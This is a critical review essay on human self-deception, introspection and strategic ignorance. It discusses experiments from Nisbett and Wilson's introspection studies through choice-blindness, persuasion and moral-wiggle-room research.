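von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, try to keep the self in the picture. They ask how it can be both deceiver and deceived, and answer that mental processes can dissociate, or come apart. They list conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. Fred might have an unconscious memory of a conversation with his doctor, or an unconscious dread of the disease. He might also travel to hospital out of habit while his deliberate thoughts are on next year's holiday. In their view the ability evolved because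 it helps people deceive others.

In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, a commentary on their article, Kurzban (2011) agrees that being wrong can help in dealing with other people, but doubts that there is a self to deceive. If Fred's mind is a collection of systems, it is unclear which one is the real Fred. The subtitle, "No 'self' and no 'deception'", also rejects the word "deception". If bad news never reaches the system that speaks, that system can be mistaken in a useful way without any part of Fred having lied to it.

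In another commentary, *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, Pinker (2011) argues that self-deception requires the mind to contain an accurate representation as well as an inaccurate one. By this standard, if Fred had simply misjudged his chances, he would be an optimist rather than self-deceived. His treatments may show that part of him has an accurate representation, but Mele's suspicion would also explain them.

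The dispute is partly about words, since both sides divide up mental processes and accept that error can be useful. They disagree more about whether the hidden information belongs to the person or only to a part of his mind. If Fred has a memory he can't consciously recall, it is natural to say that he knows the prognosis and has lost access to it. That is less natural to say if the information has only ever existed in a system that never communicates with the one that produces his speech. Kurzban says, in a short piece on hypocrisy, that we should still hold people accountable for acting against what they profess. That seems to require a person who can answer for what all the systems do together, which is close to what most people mean by a self.

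### Learning without a planner

An evolutionary benefit doesn't explain how a brain produces the behaviour. Scott Alexander proposed a mechanism in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People learn by reinforcement, so someone who visits lion country and gets mauled will make fewer plans to go there.

Perception can't learn from pleasure and pain the way we learn behaviour. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned this way would learn not to see lions. Alexander therefore distinguishes the brain systems that learn behaviour through reward and punishment from those that work out what is true, which need to be protected from reward and punishment.

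Some activities fall between the two. Turning to look at a yellowish blob is an action, but its purpose is to find something out. Alexander thinks most people would turn their heads. Yet people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often avoid checking. He suggests, "speculatively", that the brain handles such an unfamiliar task partly with systems that learn from reward. If those systems handled only 5 per cent of the task, people might just learn not to check, whereas if they handled all of it, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done even if the tax office told them otherwise.

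Suppose Fred's brain keeps a running value for opening hospital letters, which starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards how the experience felt after each letter. (These numbers are also invented.) If the first letter feels like −10, the value drops to −2. Leaving letters unopened still has a value of 0, so a learner that always picks the option with the higher value never opens another letter and won't find out if the next one contains good news. The harm from missing an appointment may come months later, too late for the learner to connect it with the unopened letter.

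What Fred says could develop in the same way. People smile when he says "I'll beat this" and go silent when he says "I'm dying." He could keep going to hospital because the visits relieve his symptoms or please his sister. Each habit can continue because it has its own rewards, without any part of his mind working out how the two fit together.

One commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* argued that Alexander had misunderstood reinforcement learning. A good learner compares actions given the situation it is in. If a lion is nearby, running away is better than staying, so the learner benefits from knowing about the lion. On this view, people leave tax letters unopened because the pain of opening one outweighs the benefit they expect, not because they learn badly.

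The commenter added that the same thing happens in organisations. Managers can't always tell the person who reports a problem from the person who caused it, so they discourage both, and employees learn to keep bad news to themselves.

Other readers attributed the difference to delay, because a lion punishes a mistake within seconds and the tax office may take years. Alexander replied with the example of someone who buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow always feels good and a red one feels bad, and the person never suffers later for misreading one, yet never starts to see red arrows as green. This is a good argument that basic perception has some protection from reward. As Alexander admits, it doesn't show how the brain protects perception. It also doesn't show that beliefs about illness get only part of that protection.

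A commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments suggested a different rule, that how much attention a thought gets depends on the chance that it is right multiplied by the value gained if it is. In a made-up example, Fred has a 5 per cent chance of recovering, which is worth 100, and a 95 per cent chance of dying, which is worth only 2 to accept because all he gains is the chance to make practical preparations. The thought of recovery scores 5 and the thought of dying scores 1.9, so Fred would think mostly about recovery even if he had the odds right. The rule explains his attention better than it explains why he claims to be sure.

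Alexander's proposal is attractive mainly because it requires few new mechanisms. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and most of the proteins they code for do basic jobs in the body, so he thinks we should be wary of any theory that requires genes to specify a detailed policy for managing one's image. Brains already learn from reward, and motivated reasoning could be a side effect of that learning.

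### Does dividing the mind explain anything?

Kurzban's account requires that some information not pass between the systems behind belief and speech. The eye's many specialised mechanisms don't show this, because two systems can do different jobs and still share all their information. Evidence from surgically separated hemispheres shows that isolation is possible, but most people's hemispheres are connected. Fred can also talk about both his treatments and his doctors' expectations, so his speaking system has the kind of information that a badly briefed press secretary would lack. It must receive the prognosis and give it too little weight, which is close to what Mele says about the whole person.

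Dividing the mind into parts also risks redescribing the behaviour instead of explaining it. We might infer from Fred's going to hospital that one part of him believes he is ill, and from his denial that another part believes he isn't. But these parts explain his behaviour only if they also predict something other than those two facts.

Some of these accounts make further predictions. If Fred's optimism evolved to keep friends investing in him, it should be stronger with a friend who might lend him money than with a stranger on a train. If he learned it from people's reactions, it should fade in a patients' group that welcomes frankness, though perhaps slowly. On Mele's account of costs, it should fade faster if the hospital would treat only people who accepted their diagnosis. Davidson's boundary makes no such prediction by itself, because a philosopher can place it wherever it is needed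 to explain the behaviour.

What Fred tells himself in private would also be informative. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a forum post, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who decides that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. This reasoning has no obvious audience. The simpler explanation is that the player wants another turn and the excuse feels good, though a defender of the press secretary account could call it practice for later excuses.

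## How well do people know why they acted?

An experimenter can test whether a detail affects how a group behaves, even though nobody can rerun the gamer's evening to see whether the excuse made a difference. The experimenter changes the detail for some people, compares what the two sets do, and then asks them why. If the detail changed what people did but hardly anyone mentions it, their reasons left out something that mattered.

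### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported a series of such studies. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

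In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide" for the detergent), from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, typically ones like "My mother uses Tide".

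That reason may well be true, though incomplete. The doubling suggests that about half of the students who gave the expected answer after learning its cue would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. The cue could hardly have worked on the others if they had never heard of Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may have been necessary but not sufficient, so people may often have been right that something else mattered more.

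People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

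Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own behaviour mostly by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only have reasoned that people usually enjoy parties for that reason, and perhaps checked that their worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider should be able to explain the behaviour about as well.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people saw only a one-line summary of each detail and guessed its effect. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement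 and 0 means none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were very accurate for intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good academic credentials should raise that rating. But the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, which people pass only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Critics later reanalysed this experiment with different statistics and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

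### The chicken shed

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who spent decades studying patients who had this surgery, explains that each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand (Gazzaniga 1998). In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

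Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes his best-known test. The patient's left hemisphere was shown a picture of a chicken claw and the right hemisphere a picture of snow. The patient then chose matching cards from a set that both hemispheres could see. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When asked about the shovel, the patient immediately said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar example. A patient whose right hemisphere receives the command "Walk" starts walking and explains that he is going to get a Coke.

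If the picture of snow never reached the speaking hemisphere, the patient was inferring the reason for the left hand's action from the action itself, much as an outsider would. The case therefore demonstrates well that someone can give a fluent reason without the information needed to give the right one, which is why Kurzban draws on it in his modular account.

Most of the research comes from about a dozen split-brain patients, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*. Their hemispheres are also still partly connected. According to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, pathways lower in the brain stay intact, and an emotional stimulus presented to one hemisphere can still affect the judgement of the other. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate, in speech or with either hand, what had appeared on either side of their vision,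 though they could not compare the two sides. Edward de Haan and others concluded in a 2020 review that the surgery disrupts a great deal, but that some functions, such as the control of action, seem to remain unified.

Apparent links between the hemispheres can also mislead. Gazzaniga once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, but the two words had been combined only on the paper, not in the patient's brain. So the newer findings don't prove that the man with the shovel could have reported the snow. But if he could, he had the facts and explained his choice poorly, and his story about the shed is weaker evidence about isolated systems than it seems.

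### The switched photograph

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals gave a wrong reason. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to identify such individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

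The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 switched rounds. Participants objected at the time in 46 of them, or 13 per cent. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the switches. More time to choose helped somewhat, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a switch.

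Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde, so that feature can't have been their reason for choosing. Others described the face they had actually picked, so some trace of the real choice survived.

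Many answers fit neither group. The average explanation of a switched choice was 38 characters long, and "she has a nice face" could apply to either woman. The researchers mention the radical possibility that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices, since the two sets of explanations are so alike. But true and false reports can sound alike, and the researchers couldn't check whether the reasons people gave for their actual choices were true.

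A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that people noticed the switch but were too polite or too unsure to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), using a computer version of the task in two experiments with 64 people in all. They switched eight of 30 choices and showed each result for five seconds while measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after switches whether or not participants reported them, and some people could later pick out switches they hadn't mentioned at the time.

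Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice more than they report. The memory test supports that for some switches. The pupil data are less convincing alone, because a pupil might widen before the person is aware that anything is wrong, and one of the groups of trials that the researchers wanted to compare had data from only 11 people. Testing people on a screen is also different from showing them a card trick in person. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic and food, says that choice blindness works better with a live experimenter. That could be because a good trick is more convincing, or because people are more reluctant to contradict someone sitting opposite them.

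This changes what the experiment shows about sincerity. A participant who praised the dark hair was confabulating if they had missed the switch, but if they had seen it, they knew which face they had preferred and were covering an awkward moment. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### When people get it right

Nisbett and Wilson expected self-reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and few other plausible causes compete with it. If a stranger hits you and you dislike him, you will know why. They also admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting which details would matter.

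In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenter expected. Someone asked about a messy crib may well assume that the crib is supposed to matter. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, and had also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

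*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection. Introspection concerns the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the pairs without knowing why the last one looked best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but introspection could still miss a hidden motive, like the one behind the businesswoman's loan.

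The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

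Morris and colleagues also applied something like Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test. They showed outsiders all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the participant's weights. Participants were still more accurate about themselves than the outsiders were, so they probably weren't just relying on common sense or on what they remembered choosing. Participants were less precise about their method, as those who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't.

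These results don't contradict the stocking study. Participants had the nine attributes in front of them the whole time, and all nine, including the kitchen, were reasons for choosing a home that few people would mind admitting. The home-choice study didn't test whether people would notice an influence they weren't considering, or admit to one that embarrassed them.

### Reasons for other people

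The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly for social uses, rather than to help people reach better conclusions alone. On their account, people use it to justify themselves, to persuade others, and to assess the reasons others give them.

If that is right, we should expect people to look mostly for reasons that support their own side, because a person defending a decision gains little from arguments against it. Their first arguments should often be weak, since starting with an easy argument and improving it if someone objects takes less effort than starting with a strong one. They should also be more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

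Emmanuel Trouche tested the last prediction with Johansson, Hall and Mercier in 2016, using a version of the switched photograph. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, so the extra scrutiny did some good.

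This fits the theory well, although it doesn't show why reasoning evolved. People might be careless with a conclusion they have already accepted, whether or not they will have to defend it. They could also learn to give one-sided reasons because doing so wins approval, just as Fred might have learned to say that he would recover.

Mercier and Sperber's account and Nisbett and Wilson's predict different explanations when the most plausible cause of an action is unflattering. Suppose a manager hires her nephew. Most outsiders would guess that the family connection helped. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the manager would apply the same common-sense theory to herself and say so too. On Mercier and Sperber's, she would look for a justification and talk about his experience. She might also be right, because she has read his application and the outsiders haven't.

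### Inaccurate or self-serving?

Most of the errors in these experiments did not benefit the people who made them. Nobody gained by crediting a stocking's weave instead of its place on the table, or by making up the explanation about the chicken shed. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose topics that wouldn't threaten anyone's self-esteem. Outsiders made much the same mistakes as participants, which suggests that both groups relied on the same faulty theory of what influences people.

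Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses, but participants persistently denied that the witnesses influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson, who discuss these experiments in their review, accept that people may have had a strong motive to deny this. Yet outsiders who only read about the experiments also predicted that other witnesses would not affect their own behavior or anyone else's, so the participants' denials could have been ordinary mistakes, even if they were convenient.

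An explanation is self-serving, rather than merely inaccurate, if the error changes with the speaker's interests. If the manager always overrates experience, even when that costs her nephew the job, she has a bad theory of hiring. But suppose she says that experience matters most when her nephew has experience and no degree, and the next year, when a niece applies with a degree and no experience, she says that degrees matter most. The reasons she gives then depend on what helps her family, whether or not she believes them.

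## Does believing one's own story make it easier to convince others?

A manager who hires her relatives may defend each choice more convincingly if she believes her own reasons. In the 1970s the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. The worked example about rule-breaking simply assumed that people see through a sincere denial less often than a lie.

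In their 2011 article, von Hippel and Trivers give three reasons why self-deception might help, and each makes a different prediction:

- **Fewer giveaway signs.** A conscious liar may sweat, fidget or hesitate. If this matters, listeners should trust a believer more than a liar who says the same words, especially when they can watch the speaker and are good at spotting lies.
- **Less mental effort.** A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the false story, while a self-deceiver only needs one version. Self-deceivers should therefore find the task easier and have more attention left for other things.
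- **Lighter punishment.** People who discover the deception should go easier on someone who meant what they said. This could make self-deception pay even if it didn't make anyone more persuasive.

They add that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than is warranted, which has its own social advantages.

The theory requires that people shift their beliefs when they would benefit from persuading others, and that the shifted beliefs make them more persuasive. Either could be true without the other. A barrister might come to believe every client without becoming more persuasive to judges, and an overconfident speaker might persuade an audience without having shifted his beliefs for that purpose.

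### Do people believe more when persuasion pays?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both parts. They gave 288 people in Munich ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and compared scores within groups of four. They then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing an "employer" in a short interview that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half didn't yet know about the interviews. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

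Since half of each group is in the top two, accurate beliefs would average 50 per cent. The control group averaged 57.8 and the contestants 62.0. This gap was barely statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when the researchers left out one person in the control group who had put their own chances at 5 per cent. But when they repeated this stage with 400 new people, the gap was larger, with contestants averaging 60.8 and the control group 54.4. Across all 688 participants, the prospect of persuading someone raised confidence by about 0.3 standard deviations.

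The contestants might have talked themselves up for some other reason, such as to feel less guilty about lying in the interview. An earlier version of the paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017), reports tests that found no support for this explanation, for wishful thinking, or for a desire to look consistent in front of the experimenter. The effect was stronger among people who thought that confidence helps in the interview, which fits Trivers's theory better.

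The same thing happens among competitive debaters. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because debaters know the assignment is random, they can't take it as a sign that their side is right.

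After those 15 minutes, debaters on opposite sides already disagreed about the facts. For example, the researchers asked how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents in a particular survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Across all the motions, debaters arguing for the proposition rated statements that helped it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposition would win most of the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect.

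Hearing the other side for an hour didn't close either gap. At the two online competitions, most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, so the debaters probably weren't just repeating their side's line to the researchers. Among more experienced debaters, factual beliefs shifted less than half as much, but confidence shifted just as much.

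These shifts are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. When debaters were asked to divide money between charities, their assigned side had no clear effect before the debate and a small one after it. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies the researchers used for comparison. They suggest that the laboratory effects may be larger because journals prefer to publish large effects and because laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are especially easy to sway.

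### How the belief shifts

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied how people gather information before trying to persuade others. They showed participants a series of short videos of a man called Mark and paid them to write about him. Those asked to make Mark look good tended to stop watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They also came to like him more, and other people found their essays more convincing. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that the reverse happened among those paid to make him look bad.

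In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave people a 30-question general knowledge test. Half of them first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own score, with a reward for accuracy. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Some participants could also choose ten of their answers to check. In the online experiment, those who had to persuade first had got 80 per cent of their chosen questions right, compared with 67 per cent for those who had to estimate their score first.

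The persuaders' scores on the questions they chose almost exactly matched their scores on the whole test, so they don't seem to have been looking for good news. The people aiming for accuracy chose questions on which they scored about 12 points lower than they did overall. That seems sensible, because checking an answer you are sure of teaches you little. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 100 students, though, the persuaders did choose flattering questions, scoring about 12 points higher on them than on the whole test.

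People can look for favourable information without trying to deceive themselves. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, as anyone preparing a speech would. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. A debater who needs arguments for free movement will collect them and may then forget how one-sided the collection is.

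Mercier favours this kind of explanation. In his commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article, he argued that such biases are by-products of other processes, including the way people reason, and didn't evolve to deceive the self. The debating experiments can't distinguish his view from Trivers's, because both predict that people will come to believe what they argue for. The two views differ about someone who has to persuade others but can't look for arguments, perhaps because the task is to smile and state a number. Trivers's view predicts that this person will still become more confident. The contestants in Munich come close to this case, but they had time before the employer's verdict to think of reasons why they might have done well.

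### Does the belief persuade anyone?

To find out whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed to vary it randomly. After the contestants had stated their beliefs, a computer showed each of them a black or red ball. The chance of seeing a black ball was three in four for contestants in the top two and one in four for the rest. A black ball was therefore good news but sometimes misleading, so two people with similar scores could go into the interview with quite different beliefs about how they had done.

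Each contestant then met four employers, one at a time, and said only one sentence to each, stating their chance of being in the top two. They could name any number. The employers, who earned money for accurate judgements, had a few seconds to study the contestant before giving their own estimate.

Among contestants who were equally likely to deserve a black ball, getting one raised the employers' estimates by nearly 6 points. The researchers calculated that each extra point of private confidence added about 0.32 points to an employer's estimate. Most of this effect remained when they adjusted for the number the contestant had said aloud. If two contestants both claimed an 80 per cent chance, but one privately thought 75 and the other 55, the employers would tend to rate the first more highly, presumably because of something in that contestant's voice or manner.

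That comparison is close to the one needed to test Trivers's theory, and it is probably the best evidence that sincerity makes people more persuasive. But the ball, not self-deception, produced the extra confidence. A low scorer who saw a black ball had received misleading information and believed it, as a sensible person might.

Combining the two parts of the experiment also suggests a small effect. If the prospect of an interview raises confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each of those points raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, self-deception would raise the estimate by one to two points out of 100. This rough calculation assumes that confidence gained by self-deception sways employers as much as confidence gained from a ball. The effect is much weaker than the phrase "we deceive ourselves to deceive others" might suggest, though a point or two could still decide a close contest,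 and small advantages can matter in evolution if they recur often enough.

In some sessions, the employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. If believers succeed because they show fewer giveaway signs, the tutorial should have increased their advantage. Instead, private confidence made no clear difference, and employers were better at picking out the real high scorers. This is weak evidence, because too few contestants in these sessions had received misleading feedback to separate the effect of belief from that of ability. Repeating the test with more of them would be useful, since most people are poor at detecting lies and showing fewer signs doesn't help a believer if nobody notices them.

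The other experiments give weaker evidence that belief persuades. Soldà and colleagues estimate that, among people who chose their own feedback, each additional question they believed they had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6 of a question. The effect was clear in the laboratory experiment and in the two experiments combined, but not in the online experiment alone. The researchers also assume that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writers' confidence. But the people who had to persuade first had also seen better results, and could truthfully write that they had checked ten answers and got eight right, which readers would find convincing whatever the writer believed.

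The study of Mark has a similar problem, because someone who stopped watching early had fewer bad deeds to leave out of the essay. At the debating competitions, judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose earlier beliefs suited the side they drew, but the evidence was marginal. Those debaters may also have known more about their side.

*Good Liars Are Neither "Dark" Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), by Gordon Wright and colleagues, suggests otherwise. Participants told each other truths and lies in a group game. Those who scored higher for self-deception on questionnaires were generally less credible and felt less confident when they lied. People who found lying more acceptable were better at it, perhaps because they had practised more.

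This counts against the idea that self-deceptive people make good liars in general. It is weaker evidence against Trivers's theory, which predicts an advantage when speakers believe the particular thing they say. The players knew they were lying, and someone who usually thinks too well of themselves has no special reason to believe a false statement that an experimenter asked them to make.

### Sweat and effort

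Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, looked for giveaway signs directly. They asked 32 people in Italy to solve puzzles and then convince a supposed expert in lie detection that they had done very well. Before each interview, a computer gave them invented feedback saying that they were either certainly or only probably among the best or the worst. The researchers measured the participants' sweating response by how well their skin conducted electricity.

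The response was largest when participants had to contradict bad news that was certain, smallest when they had good news that was certain, and in between when the feedback was uncertain. Participants rated themselves least convincing when they lied, more convincing when the feedback was uncertain, and most convincing when they had certain good news. Responses to two control questions asked just beforehand didn't differ between the conditions, which makes it less likely that the larger response came only from being upset at being told one is among the worst.

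The researchers suggest that people deceived themselves when the feedback was vague, but this is speculation because they didn't measure what participants privately believed after the feedback. Someone who thinks their statement has a fair chance of being true may feel less like a liar without having deceived themselves. The "expert" was working with the researchers, so the experiment can't show whether a listener would have noticed the difference. Facial muscles, which a listener could at least see, showed no clear difference between lying and telling the truth.

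The evidence on mental effort is weaker. Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, used a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. People who take such a test often predict that they will do very well on a second test without the answers, as if their first score had reflected what they know. The researchers counted students in this position as self-deceivers. Another group, the deceivers, also saw the answers, but marked their own second test and knew that nobody would check. When asked afterwards how demanding the experiment was, the deceivers gave it an average score of 62, the self-deceivers 34 and a control group 29.

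These groups did different things, so the deceivers may have reported more effort because they had to mark and add up their answers. Nobody had to keep up a lie in front of a questioner, which is when self-deception is supposed to save effort. In a second experiment, students planned to deceive either a teacher or other students. Jian and colleagues write that deceiving the higher-status person was more demanding, but their averages show the opposite (34 against 58).

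In a third experiment, students who had seen the answers overestimated their next score by more if they also had to memorise 12 different numbers. This may mean that people deceive themselves more when their minds are busy, but distracted students might also have forgotten to allow for the help they had on the first test. Valdesolo and DeSteno found that a busy mind removes the double standard, which suggests that any link between effort and self-deception depends on the task.

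### When the truth comes out

None of these experiments tested how listeners treat a speaker after finding out the truth. Mercier's other objection is that overconfidence may help at first but can backfire once other people see that it is unjustified.

Suppose the manager's nephew turns out to be hopeless at his job. If her colleagues think she honestly believed in him, they may not punish her, as von Hippel and Trivers predict. But they would be foolish to rely on her next recommendation, because she has shown that her judgement can't be trusted. Whether this does more damage than a lie presumably depends on whether people need her judgement or her honesty.

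Some evidence suggests that the social benefits of overconfidence can last. Soldà and colleagues describe a study by Sean Murphy and others that followed 894 high school boys for two school years. Boys who were overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular over time, even though their classmates had presumably often seen them play. But the study was observational, so some other trait may have made these boys both overconfident and popular. Classmates may also forgive overconfidence about sport more readily than investors forgive a founder's wrong forecasts.

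### Is overconfidence self-deception?

Overconfidence can arise without self-deception, but most of these experiments measure confidence and call the excess self-deception. People tend to rank themselves too highly on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, and some economists have shown that this can happen when everyone reasons correctly from limited information. For example, someone who has answered most questions easily may not know that everyone else did too.

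This objection is weaker against a comparison between two groups who took the same test. If people who expect to persuade someone are more confident than people who don't, the difficulty of the test can't explain the difference. But the more confident group may also be closer to the truth. In Soldà and colleagues' online experiment, participants whose first task was to be accurate underestimated their scores by 1.4 questions on average, while those whose first task was to persuade underestimated theirs by only 0.6. However, the need to persuade also made participants overrate their rank among the others even more.

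Mele's definition is even harder to apply to individual cases. A contestant who has just finished a puzzle test, with no score and no idea how the others did, has little evidence to go against. None of these experiments looked for the accurate belief that Pinker requires. Researchers could look for it by offering contestants, after the last interview, far more money for an accurate estimate than they could have earned by persuading. If contestants immediately returned to their earlier, lower estimates, they had probably retained that belief all along. If they didn't, the interview had changed their minds, leaving them slightly more confident in their intelligence than the test justified.

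## How do people profit from not finding out?

The contestants in Munich could gain by thinking slightly too well of themselves. People can also gain from strategic ignorance, like the gamer who never asks the administrators about the loophole. It is hard to recognise from outside, because people who fail to find something out are usually just busy or not very interested. Economists have therefore studied it in a setting where people can learn a relevant fact for free with one click.

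### A free button

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. The stranger had no say, and most choosers gave up the extra dollar.

Other choosers saw their own payoffs, again $6 or $5, but not the stranger's. They knew they were equally likely to be in either of two games. The conflict game had the same payoffs as before. In the aligned game, the stranger's payoffs were swapped, so taking the $6 also gave the stranger $5. Choosers could click a button to see which game they were in before deciding, or choose without looking.

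Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment and reported both sets of results in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), gives the share who declined to look in the original experiment as 44 per cent.

| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5 each when all payoffs were open | 74% | 78% |
| Chose $5 each in the conflict game when they could avoid looking | 37% | 22% |
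| Declined to look | 44% | 53% |
| Took the $6 without looking, conflict game | 100% | 100% |
| Took the $6 without looking, aligned game | 67% | 100% |
| Looked, then took the $6 in the conflict game | 25% | 60% |

In the original experiment, the share of generous choices halved once people could avoid knowing how their choice affected the stranger. Among those who didn't look, 100 per cent took the $6 in one game and 67 per cent in the other. That difference must be chance, because they couldn't tell which game they were in. The percentages fit 16 choosers in each game, with 14 of the 32 declining to look. If that is right, 12 of the 14 took the $6, and the other two gave up a dollar without knowing whether this would help or hurt the stranger.

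Larson and Capra worried that people might have left the button alone for reasons other than wanting to stay ignorant. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. So they replaced the button with two labelled folders, one with the stranger's payoffs and one without, and each chooser had to open one. Choosers took their money from envelopes in private, so even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. About half still opened the folder without the stranger's payoffs.

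That is useful evidence, but only 27 of the 54 students made choices, and they were split between three conditions. One person's choice could move some of these percentages by ten points or more. The 60 per cent who looked and took the $6 anyway may be only three people out of five. Larson and Capra suggest that these people felt less guilty because the stranger wouldn't know whether they had looked, but the figure could easily be due to chance.

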